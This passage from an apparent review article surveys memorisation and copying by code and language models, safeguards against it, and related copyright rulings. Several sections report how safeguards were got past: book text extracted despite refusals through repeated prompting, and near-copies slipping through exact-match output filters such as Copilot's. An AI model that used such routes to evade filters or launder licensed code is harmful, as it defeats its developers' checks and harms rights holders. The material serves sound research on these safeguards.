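| StarCoder2 15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | no copies |
| CodeGemma 7B | 3 (0.07%) | 33% of 3 | no copies |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 (0.02%) | 0% of 1 | no copies |
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | no copies | no copies |

The paper's headline range of 0.88% to 2.01% covers DeepSeek-Coder-V2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the three models that were then best at programming. Across all 14 models, 0.74% of outputs were copies.

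These rates are probably well above those for everyday programming. The functions are among the most duplicated in open source, and repetition is the main cause of memorisation. The prompt also recreates the original file, including the function's name and description, whereas a programmer who needs something new writes their own.

Results for WizardCoder give a rough idea of the effect. On functions drawn at random from its training data, 0.24% of its outputs met the same standard, compared with 0.64% for the version tested on LiCoEval. Some of this difference comes from the selection, because many of the random functions were too short or simple to meet the standard even if the model copied them exactly, and the two versions of WizardCoder also differ.

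On the other hand, LiCoEval used a strict standard for copying and compared each output only with the function that the prompt came from, so it would not have counted a function copied from another project. Its rates are therefore best read as minimum rates for completing popular open-source functions.

### Naming the right licence

The models named the correct licence for about 60% of the 410 copies of permissively licensed code, but for only two of the 25 copies of copyleft code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both of those correct answers.

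Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter their models' answers to avoid admitting that code came from a copyleft project. A simpler explanation is that the models were guessing. The Apache licence covers 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache" would be right for about that share of the permissive code and none of the copyleft code. The results of the three OpenAI models are very close to this. If they were guessing, their good scores on permissive code don't show that they knew where the code came from.

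The prompt includes the opening comments, where a licence normally appears, so some models may have been given the answer. Their failures on copyleft code suggest that the prompt usually didn't contain it.

Models also copied copyleft code less often, reproducing 0.16% of the copyleft functions compared with 0.95% of the permissively licensed ones. Copyleft functions make up 27% of the benchmark but only 6% of the copies. A likely reason is that some developers exclude copyleft projects from their training data. Xu and colleagues point to StarCoder2, which copied no copyleft code and whose developers checked the licence of every file. But StarCoder2 made only 13 copies, and at the average rate of 6%, fewer than one of them would be copyleft. Four other models also copied permissive code but no copyleft code.

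### The effect of the surrounding code

A coding assistant is usually given much more than one function's description. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) tested how much the extra context matters, using GPT-4 Turbo and 6,917 functions of at least ten lines from popular copyleft Java projects. The model wrote each function five times, and the researchers counted a version as suspicious if the plagiarism detector JPlag scored it 0.7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

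| Prompt | Functions whose average score was suspicious | Functions with at least one suspicious answer |
|---|---|---|
| First line and description | 1.48% | 3.35% |
| The same, plus the rest of the class | 9.73% | 19.50% |

When the prompt contained only a function's first line and description, all five answers scored zero for 83% of the functions. When it also included the rest of the class (a group of related functions and data, often a whole file in Java), the suspicious share was about six times as high.

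Some of this increase may come from memorisation, since the surrounding code could help the model recall the file. But the class also shows which variables and helper functions to use, which leaves fewer sensible ways to write the missing part. Repeating the test on classes written after the model's training would have separated these explanations, but Colombo and colleagues did not do this. The 9.73% is therefore an upper estimate of memorised copying by this measure.

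The situation in the larger prompt is also unusual. A programmer who has a copyleft class open with one function missing is probably working on that project and already has to follow its licence. Colombo and colleagues worry more about someone who unknowingly accepts one copied function and then receives more from the same source.

To approximate this, they added only the class's access methods, which are very short functions that read or change a stored value. Among 631 functions already found suspicious with the full class, the share with a suspicious average score rose from 4.12% to 9.66%. Even this commonplace code made the output more like the original, although it too reveals the names of the class's data.

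The results seem to conflict with GitHub's finding that Copilot copies most when it has little context. Copying probably depends on whether the context is new. In an empty file, the most likely continuation is something that thousands of files contain, and in a file copied from a known project, it is the rest of that project. Neither is a likely continuation of code written for a new purpose.

Telling GPT-4 Turbo not to copy any known implementation made no detectable difference in a test on 233 of the functions it had reproduced most closely. A similar instruction reduced overlap in prose, though, perhaps because prose leaves more room for rewording than code does.

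### Plagiarism scores and code clones

The highest published figures for commercial assistants come from Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CODEIPPROMPT*. They made about 179,000 short prompts from the first lines of licensed functions in five programming languages and from the functions' comments. For each prompt they tested, a model wrote ten answers. They scored the answers with two plagiarism detectors, JPlag and Dolos, and kept the highest score. They counted scores above 0.5 as potential plagiarism, a threshold that agreed well with the judgement of nine experienced programmers.

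They then drew random groups of 50 results and calculated how often a group contained at least one above the threshold. This happened for 61% of groups with GPT-4, 64% with Copilot, 65% with ChatGPT and 75% with Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of Copilot.

These figures are the share of groups of 50 results that contain at least one match, which is much higher than the share of individual results that match. If 61% of groups contain a match, the formula for repeated attempts gives a rate of about 1.9% for individual results. The rate for Codex is about 2.7%. Colombo and colleagues mistake the group figures for individual rates when they describe them as a probability of more than 50% that a model returns copyleft code when asked for a function it has seen. Each result also seems to be the best of ten answers. If so, the rate for a single answer is between about 0.2% and 3%,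 depending on how often several answers to the same prompt match.

A threshold of 0.5 is also lenient for short functions, because different programmers often write them in similar ways. Yu and colleagues had no control group of functions that the models could not have seen, so some of their matches are probably coincidences.

In *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions*, Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022) measured how quickly matches with the training data disappear as the generated code gets longer. They trained a small model on Java functions, deleted a block of two to six statements from other functions and had the model fill the gap. They then searched all the training data for clones of about 8,750 of the model's answers.

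| Length of the answer | Identical to training code | Identical apart from names and types |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 statements | about 10% | about 80% |
| At least 5 statements | about 0.1% | about 2.5% |

Because two-statement blocks are so short, the 80% mostly reflects how repetitive programming is. One clone was standard code for turning text into a number. The model copied more exactly when its training data contained more near-duplicates, as models trained on prose do.

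Ciniselli and colleagues concluded that tools like Copilot, which can write whole functions, are very unlikely to copy from their training data. Their model was too weak to support that conclusion. It filled only about 3% of the gaps in the test code correctly, and larger models memorise much more. LiCoEval later found exactly copied comments and long copied functions in the output of several commercial models.

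Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Code Clones from Commercial AI Code Generators*, tested three commercial tools for the same two grades of clone, exact and renamed. The highest combined rate they found was 7.50%, but counting renamed clones is a much looser test than LiCoEval's.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | System | Task | Match rule | Unit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
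| GitHub, 2021 | Copilot | Daily work in Python | Run of 60 "words", then sorting by hand | Suggestions | 0.009% (0.10% before sorting) |
| Ciniselli and colleagues, 2022 | Small research model | Fill a gap in a Java function | Identical to training code | Answers | 10% (2 or more statements), 0.1% (5 or more) |
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Copilot, Codex | Write a function from its first line | Plagiarism score above 0.5 | Groups of 50 results | 61–75% |
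| GitHub, 2023 | Copilot | Customers' work | Match with public code | Suggestions | Under 1% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 14 models | Complete a widely reused Python function | Similar text and an identical comment | Functions | 0–2.17% |
| Colombo and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | Write a copyleft Java function from its description | Average JPlag score of 0.7 or more | Functions | 1.48% |
| Colombo and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | The same, with the rest of the class | Average JPlag score of 0.7 or more | Functions | 9.73% |
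| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Three commercial tools | Code generation | Exact or renamed clone | Generated code | Up to 7.50% |

Most of the variation in reported rates comes from the test method. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 0.60% on LiCoEval, 1.48% when given a Java description and 9.73% when given the rest of the class, while the rate for the closely related GPT-4 was 61%. Copilot's rates range from 0.009% to 64%, although Copilot changed between the tests.

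The unit of counting makes the largest difference to the reported rate. Counting in groups of 50 turns a rate of about 2% into one above 60%. The rule for what counts as a match matters nearly as much. In the study by Ciniselli and colleagues, the same answers gave a rate of 10% or 80%, depending on whether copies with renamed variables counted. The studies also searched different material. GitHub compared each suggestion with all of Copilot's training code, so it could find a copy from anywhere in that code, while LiCoEval checked against a single function.

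Models are easiest to compare within LiCoEval, which gave all 14 the same task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied 84 functions and GPT-4o copied 47, a gap too large to be chance. The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo's 29 and GPT-4 Turbo's 25 could easily be chance. Programming skill explains only part of the pattern. Codestral copied the most functions despite scoring lower than most of the other models on a standard programming test, and GLM-4 scored higher than Codestral but copied none. Developers may have used different training data or differed in how thoroughly they removed duplicates, but LiCoEval can't show which.

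GitHub's 2021 count is the most relevant to ordinary work because it used real suggestions and included only matches long enough to exclude most coincidences. It is also the oldest count, and GitHub sells the product it was measuring.

### Coding agents

All these tests cover a suggestion or a single function, but many programmers now give whole tasks to coding agents, which read and edit files, run tests and correct their own mistakes. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects and had written almost all of the code in a large proportion of them.

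No one appears to have published how often agents copy on ordinary tasks, and the newest models named in the table date from 2024. The closest evidence from late 2026 is about agents that rewrite a program they are given.

It follows a dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. In March 2026, its maintainer released a version rewritten with a coding agent and changed the licence from the LGPL, a copyleft licence, to the MIT licence. The original author objected that people who had seen the old code could not change its licence by rewriting it. The maintainer replied that JPlag measured at most 1.29% similarity between the two versions.

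In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave agents full access to the code of six copyleft Python projects and had them rewrite it. For 54 of the rewrites, they told the agents to redesign the project from the ground up. JPlag scored 42 of these below 25% similarity and six below 5%.

The scores also varied from run to run. The researchers ran each combination of agent and project three times with the same prompt. In 7 of the 18 combinations, at least one run scored above 25% and at least one scored below. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, and the choice of agent accounted for less than 1%.

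Because the researchers asked for a rewrite, these results do not show how often an agent copies unprompted. They do suggest that the usual tools would undercount copying by agents, since an agent can work directly from a project's code and still produce code that scores low on JPlag. Moumoula and colleagues also looked for other traces of the original, such as the same external libraries and distinctive constants, but programs they had written independently for the same tasks often shared just as many.

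Copying is also hard to measure in finished projects. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used a detector to find code that a language model had probably written in projects such as Pandas and Kafka. It compared this code with GPTCloneBench, a collection of code clones made with the help of GPT-3. Usually less than 1% matched, and the highest share was 3.09%. But a match with that collection doesn't show that the code came from a licensed project, and the detector may have mistaken human code for a model's.

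Agents could copy more or less often than the older assistants. An agent that starts a new project writes many files from scratch, which is when Copilot copied most. Once the project has its own structure, the context becomes more specific and copying should be rarer. Agents can also open other people's code on the web or in installed packages, so they may copy some code that the model never memorized. Because an agent may write hundreds of functions for one project, the project is much more likely to contain a copy than any single function is.

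## Tests of safeguards against copying

A developer can try to prevent copying before, during or after training, or while the model is writing an answer. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the authors' lawsuit, describes a measure at each of these stages for the models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

| Measure | When it applies | What OpenAI does |
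|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Before training | Removes repeated text, including near-copies since GPT-3, and for later models looks for passages that book reviews often quote |
| Training adjustments | During training | Works through the whole dataset before repeating any excerpt, and discourages the model from fitting the quirks of single examples |
| Post-training | After training | Trains the model to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text |
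| Bloom filter | While the model writes | Compares the output with an index of selected training sequences |

The training adjustments include dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Neither can single out copyrighted text. OpenAI acknowledges that nothing in this stage of training lets a model distinguish a common idiom or the Gettysburg Address from a copyrighted passage that hundreds of websites quote.

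OpenAI calls the four safeguards "highly effective" and cites the low rates of copying in its ChatGPT logs, but those rates don't show how much the safeguards reduced copying. Measuring that would require sending the same prompts to the same model with and without each safeguard, and OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

### Skipping tokens during training

Differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one example can influence a model, is the strictest way to prevent memorisation. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues call it the gold standard in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), but note that it makes models worse and that no leading language model was trained this way.

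A cheaper method, the *goldfish loss*, comes from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024). In ordinary training, the software measures the model's error on every token and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out:

loss = −(1/|*G*|) Σ *G*ᵢ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *G*ᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each skipped token from its general knowledge, and one wrong prediction can make the rest of the text diverge from the original.

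The gaps have to stay in the same places, because a model trained on a passage many times with random gaps would eventually learn every token. Whether a token is skipped therefore depends on the few tokens before it, which are the same in every exact copy.

The goldfish loss has a larger effect on longer passages. In one example from the paper, it lowers the chance of reproducing 16 tokens from 98.41% to 75.26%. These figures fit a model that skipped every third token in training and gives the correct token a probability of 95% where tokens were skipped and 99.9% elsewhere. At the same probabilities, the chance of reproducing 200 tokens is about 82% with ordinary training and 3% with the goldfish loss.

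*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) later tested the method on larger models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their training data included repeated passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and used ROUGE-L to compare the next 500 it generated with the original. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The method skipped only 2% of tokens, and the goldfish models did about as well as or better than the ordinary ones on general tests.

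*Democratizing AI* (2025) tested the goldfish loss on models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. This method leaves some tokens, about half in this test, out of the training loss to keep the model from learning them. Exact copying fell to roughly the level for text outside the experiment's training data. It still rose slightly as the 405-billion-parameter model trained, probably because that model had already memorised some of the skipped tokens when its developer first trained it on Wikipedia. The goldfish loss does not remove tokens a model has already memorised.

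Near-duplicates are a likely weakness. If a copy differs by a word just before a gap, the gap may move, and the model can learn the missing token from that copy. Web collections contain thousands of slightly different versions of some passages, so tests that insert identical copies may overstate the protection. *Apertus* found no verbatim memorisation with this kind of training, but it also used test passages inserted unchanged.

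### Refusals and standing instructions

Refusal training shows a trained model requests for copyrighted text and rewards it for declining them. OpenAI writes that this was "enormously successful" in its internal evaluations and that it kept improving the method through 2023 and 2024. The company does not say how many requests it tested, how often the models refused them, or how often they refused harmless requests.

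Independent evidence is less favourable. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues recovered book text from four production models despite the models' safeguards. They needed 5,179 attempts to get GPT-4.1 to continue the first *Harry Potter* novel, about 20 times as many as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Refusals can therefore make extraction much more laborious without preventing it.

Refusal training also does little to prevent accidental copying. Someone who asks for a tutorial on setting up a web server has not requested copyrighted text, so there is no reason for the model to refuse, even if its answer contains a page of somebody else's code.

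Companies also give their chatbots a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, notes that Anthropic's instructions for Claude's search tool tell it not to output more than a short sentence of text from a fetched page. Such an instruction is one of the few safeguards that can cover text from the web as well as text the model memorized in training. However, it depends on the model following it, and Aerni and colleagues found that asking for original text reduced overlap without eliminating it.

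### How a Bloom filter blocks text

An output filter does not depend on the model's cooperation, but it has to be fast. Searching trillions of words before releasing each token would be impractical. A *Bloom filter* replaces the text with a compact array of bits:

1. The developer starts with an array in which every bit is 0.
2. Software cuts the text to be blocked into overlapping sequences of, say, ten tokens. It runs each sequence through several hash functions, each of which converts it into a position in the array, and sets the bits at those positions to 1.
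3. When the model proposes a token, the software takes the last ten tokens, including the new one, and calculates their positions in the same way.
4. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is not in the index. If all of them are 1, the filter treats the sequence as a match.

In a filter with 16 bits and three hash functions, one indexed sequence might set bits 3, 8 and 14, and another might set bits 5, 8 and 11. A new sequence that hashes to bits 3, 6 and 11 passes because bit 6 is still 0. A sequence that hashes to bits 5, 11 and 14 triggers the filter, although nobody indexed it, because the two indexed sequences together set all three bits.

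Such false alarms become rarer as the array grows. With *b* bits per indexed sequence and *h* hash functions, the chance of a false alarm at each check is about (1 − e^(−*h*/*b*))^*h*. Ten bits and seven functions give a 0.8% chance, or about four false alarms in a 500-token answer. Twenty bits and 14 functions give less than 0.01%.

A filter that checks output against an index of exact sequences blocks every sequence in the index, but no others. Ippolito and colleagues built one for the Pile, a dataset of about 800 gigabytes. Indexing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. They reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out sequences that occur only once, since models mostly memorise repeated text.

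OpenAI also indexes only part of its training data. It ran internal tests to find the sequences that its models were more likely to regurgitate and put those in the filter. News Plaintiffs describe a similar selection in Project Giraffe, the internal programme that they say produced a filter. By their account, OpenAI "pruned" datasets of Times articles, keeping only text whose likelihood of regurgitation was above a threshold. This is a sensible way to save space, but it makes the filter's coverage depend on the tests. The filter will probably lack any passage that a model reproduces only in response to a kind of prompt OpenAI did not try.

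### Near-copies that pass an exact filter

A filter can check a finished answer and reject it, or check each token as the model writes. Rejecting whole answers works badly when the model is very likely to produce a memorised passage, because every new attempt may repeat it. Ippolito and colleagues therefore designed MemFree to check each token. If the next token would complete an indexed sequence, MemFree sets its probability to zero and the model picks another.

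Replacing any token that would complete an indexed sequence guarantees that no such sequence appears in the output, but the model can often return to the original text right after the substitute. Under a ten-token rule, a 50-token passage can pass if every tenth token differs, even though 90% of it is identical. The substitutes in the experiments included "&" for "and", misspellings and changes to punctuation or spacing. Most readers would still recognise the result as a copy.

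Ippolito and colleagues tested the MemFree filter on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, using 50-token openings from the Pile and an index of sequences that occur at least ten times. Without the filter, larger models produced text closer to the original. With it, the BLEU similarity score stayed around 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for all model sizes. The filter removed much of the copying but left considerable overlap. In 0.16% of cases, it raised the similarity score by more than 0.1, because the substitute token led the model back to the original text. The researchers found no loss of performance on other tasks.

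Measurements that count only exact copies can also miss near-copies. Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages when they also counted outputs with a BLEU score above 0.75, though they caution that a person might not call every one of those outputs a copy. The benefit of a filter also depends on the kind of resemblance being tested. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a similar filter left the copying of plot events almost unchanged.

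### GitHub Copilot's duplicate filter

By 2022, GitHub let Copilot users "block suggestions matching public code". According to GitHub's 2023 documentation, quoted in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the filter compared a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. It hid the suggestion if it found "a match, or a near match".

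Because the filter also checks the surrounding code, it can catch short suggestions. The line with Quake's constant has only 28 characters, but it could still trigger the filter if the programmer's file already contained the lines before it. The filter doesn't compare suggestions with code that was never public on GitHub, even if the model trained on a copy from elsewhere.

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter on the Quake function. The filter blocked the rest of the function when they entered its ordinary opening, but other prompts produced the function in forms that the filter did not block. Near-copies also appeared when the researchers supplied only the start of widely duplicated text. One was a GPL notice with misspelled words and stray capital letters. Another differed from the original only in its spacing, although GitHub's documentation said that the filter ignored spaces.

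These results are from 2022, and the researchers sent their paper to GitHub before publishing it. The "near match" in the 2023 documentation may describe a stricter filter, but the quoted description doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a function with renamed variables would count as one.

GitHub's code referencing tool shows the programmer where matching code appears instead of blocking the suggestion, so they can look up the licence and decide whether to use the code. Both blocking and referencing depend on detecting the match. If a small change to a copied function prevents detection, the programmer sees the suggestion with no warning.

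### Blocking a particular work on request

Copyright owners may ask a company to stop a finished model from reproducing a specific work. Wei, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called CoTaEval to test whether this can be done, using CNN articles and book chapters as the works to block. In one set of tests, they fine-tuned a model on these texts to make it memorise them. In the other, they placed the text in the prompt, as a search tool would.

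A good method should stop the copying but leave the unprotected facts in the blocked works available. CoTaEval therefore also tests whether the model can answer questions about the articles and summarise the books. It also measures how well the model does on general tests and how much slower it becomes.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model not to reproduce copyrighted text | Some reduction, but copying continued |
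| MemFree | Blocks exact sequences from the listed works | Some reduction, but copying continued |
| Top-*k* perturbation | Adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest tokens | Less copying, but a significant loss of facts from the blocked works |
| Unlearning | Trains the model further to make it forget the works | Less copying, but a significant loss of facts from the blocked works |
| R-CAD | Lowers the scores of tokens that the blocked text makes more likely | Effective, but slower and with a risk of worse answers |

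R-CAD, short for reversed context-aware decoding, first finds the blocked text most relevant to the user's request. The model then scores every possible next token twice, once with the user's prompt and once with the blocked text as context. The software combines the two scores, using a weight α that sets the strength of the correction:

new score = (1 + α) × score from the prompt − α × score with the blocked text

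Suppose α is 1 and, from the prompt alone, the model gives the novel's next word a score of 5 and an alternative a score of 4. With the novel as context, the original word's score rises to 9 and the alternative's stays at 4. The new scores are 2 × 5 − 9 = 1 for the original word and 2 × 4 − 4 = 4 for the alternative, so the model is now more likely to choose the alternative. The method is slow partly because it scores the words twice.

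No method did well on every measure. Unlearning has the most awkward drawback for a news publisher's request, because removing an article's wording can also remove its facts, which anyone may use. The memorisation tests also used texts that the researchers had only just trained the model on. A novel that appears in the training data in hundreds of versions could be harder to suppress.

### Copies that remain in the weights

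A model's weights may still hold a copy of a passage even when a safeguard stops the public chatbot from reproducing it. A filter doesn't change the weights, so any blocked passage the model had memorised is still there. Refusal training does change them, but the return of book text in the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B suggests that it doesn't necessarily erase memorised passages. Unlearning may not erase them either, since a model that no longer reproduces a passage in one test may do so after more training or with a different prompt.

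No outside evidence confirms OpenAI's claims about what each of its safeguards contributes. The company bases its statement about refusals on internal evaluations, and it used internal tests to choose the sequences for the Bloom filter. The outside evidence covers the combined system. It supports OpenAI's claim that users rarely receive long copied passages, but the count in the logs would be low whether the filter blocked many copies or almost never had anything to block.

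## How courts have used the evidence

If a filter keeps memorised text from users but leaves it in the model's weights, a court has to decide which fact matters. The main American rulings so far have depended on what users receive. A Munich court also considered what the weights contain and found infringement there too.

### Outputs in the fair use rulings of 2025

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart that training a language model on copyrighted books was fair use. American courts weigh four factors when deciding fair use, and copied output affects two of them: whether the new use is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original, and whether it harms the market for the original. If a chatbot gave its users whole novels, both factors would weigh against fair use.

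In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. The assumption did not help the authors, because they never claimed that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Anthropic used software to filter both users' requests and the model's answers. Alsup wrote that the authors would have a different case if users had received infringing text.

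The ruling therefore rests on an assumption about the weights and an undisputed point about the outputs, not on measurements of either. The assumption probably favoured the authors, since Cooper and colleagues found that most open-weight models had memorised little of most books. Tests that Ahmed and colleagues began about two months after the ruling showed that extraction was possible despite Claude's safeguards, though few ordinary users would make the effort required.

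Alsup also ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. That claim did not depend on what Claude could reproduce, and the company settled it for $1.5 billion.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge had test results from Meta's expert, who used prompts designed to extract memorised text and got no more than 50 tokens of any plaintiff's book from any Llama model. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that Llama could not reproduce enough of the books to matter. He was more receptive to the argument that large numbers of AI-written books could compete with human authors, but the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence for it. Lemley and Cooper also note that he emphasised this lack of evidence.

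Researchers use 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the minimum for showing that a model has memorised a passage, whereas Chhabria treated 50 tokens as too little to harm a book's sales. These positions are compatible because a match that short can be good evidence of what is in the weights without being a substitute for a novel.

The finding is convincing for the books in the case. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, but most of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Evidence from the same model would have been very different if J.K. Rowling had been the plaintiff.

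The 13 authors have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing differing rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Its evidence was much simpler than that in New York. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions. The Munich court largely ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

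The judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and inferred that the models contained them. They did not need to know how often users ask for these songs. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that they found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT, and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

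The inference about the weights fits the technical evidence. Many websites print the lyrics of well-known songs, and models memorise repeated text best. A prompt that gives only a song's title contains almost none of the lyrics, so it cannot explain a long match.

OpenAI relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. The court decided that the exception covers the copies a developer makes to prepare and analyse training data, but not lasting copies in the finished model. The ruling differs most from *Bartz* on this point, since Alsup assumed that the weights contained the books and still found the training to be fair use.

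The order tells OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. An output filter could stop the reproduction but would leave the memorised lyrics in the model's weights. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the court acknowledged that removing training data from a model is hard, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests that this may require a combination of filters, licences and retraining.

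GEMA lost on one point, its claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The court did not consider such errors a serious enough intrusion (MME, 2026).

The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The EU Court of Justice may decide the underlying question. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges said that a Hungarian case already before that court, C-250/25, would clarify how to interpret the law.

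The outcome of a similar dispute in California may depend on who caused the output. In March 2026, music publishers asked a federal court to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear.

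At a hearing in late October, Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter because lyrics that a publisher's investigator obtained show what Claude can reproduce, but the evidence of what the public received is in customers' conversations.

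### The consolidated OpenAI cases

Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled on fair use in the New York cases as of early December 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen lawsuits reached his court together in April 2025. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide the main questions by summary judgment (without a trial). On 6 November, he allowed 56 outside organisations, individuals or groups of them to file briefs. *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (The Authors Guild, 2026) reports that the two sides in the authors' case had finished submitting their arguments by 24 November and that the court still had to schedule a hearing.

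At an earlier stage, in 2025, Stein twice declined to dismiss claims that particular answers were too similar to the plaintiffs' works. He found only that the claims were plausible enough to continue. In a California case, another judge rejected the broader argument that every answer from a model infringes because the developer trained it on protected books. Lemley and Cooper cite all three decisions, which together suggest that a plaintiff needs examples of copied text and cannot rely on the training data alone to show that the answers infringe.

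OpenAI now uses the low count in the ChatGPT logs in its defence of training, according to PayAuthors. The publishers respond mainly with arguments that do not depend on a high count. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their claim that training on articles and fetching them to answer questions both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news. The publishers also argue that OpenAI and Microsoft's own experts admitted the models did not need news articles to generalise.

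In an outside brief, the Wikimedia Foundation argued that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, according to Rijo. If Judge Stein accepts that distinction, he could find that models rarely reproduce memorised articles and still rule that reproducing fetched pages is not fair use.

Part of the authors' case concerns the downloading of books rather than model outputs. Microsoft argues that OpenAI downloaded books from pirate libraries for transformative training and that Microsoft itself downloaded nothing, according to PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026).

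In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) writes that Stein's decision will be the first on AI training in the federal circuit that includes New York, and the first anywhere to address news publishers' claims. He explains that the motions cover both books and news articles. The results could differ for the two, since a news article conveys more unprotected facts than a novel does, and a chatbot's summary may replace the article without copying a sentence.

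### Copilot and missing copyright notices

In *Doe v. GitHub*, the main American case on code, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot and OpenAI's Codex can reproduce open-source code without the author's name, copyright notice or licence. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids intentionally removing or altering such *copyright management information*.

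The dispute was first about how exact a copy had to be. The trial judge, Jon Tigar, required the code without the notice to be identical to the original. He dismissed the claim for failing this requirement, then certified the question for an early appeal in September 2024, according to Sinatra (2024) in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*. Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*, report that the programmers told the appeal court in February 2026 that the statute contains no such rule.

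A rule that requires copies to be identical would exclude much of the copying that researchers find in code, because renaming one variable in a 30-line function would defeat the claim.

Research on memorisation played a part in the dismissal. The programmers had cited *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* as evidence that Copilot would reproduce their code. Tigar pointed out that, according to the same paper, Copilot rarely produces memorised code in ordinary use, and does so mostly when the prompt contains a long excerpt close to the training data. GitHub's own count of Copilot's suggestions supports this. The paper's high completion rates came from prefix prompts, so Tigar was right that they did not show what most programmers would see.

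In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers could sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would copy their code. Their complaint included examples that were "essentially verbatim". But he ruled that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, so it does not "remove or alter" one from an existing copy.

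Under this reasoning, it matters less whether the copy is identical. A near-copy could still help a programmer who has other evidence that someone removed a notice. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), similarity can serve as circumstantial evidence of removal, and AI-generated code can still lead to liability. CCIA, a trade association, had filed a brief supporting the companies, so its concession has some credibility.

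The ruling's description of how Copilot writes is largely accurate. If a model starts a memorised function at its first line, it predicts one token after another from there and never generates the licence notice from the top of the file, so there is no notice to delete at that stage.

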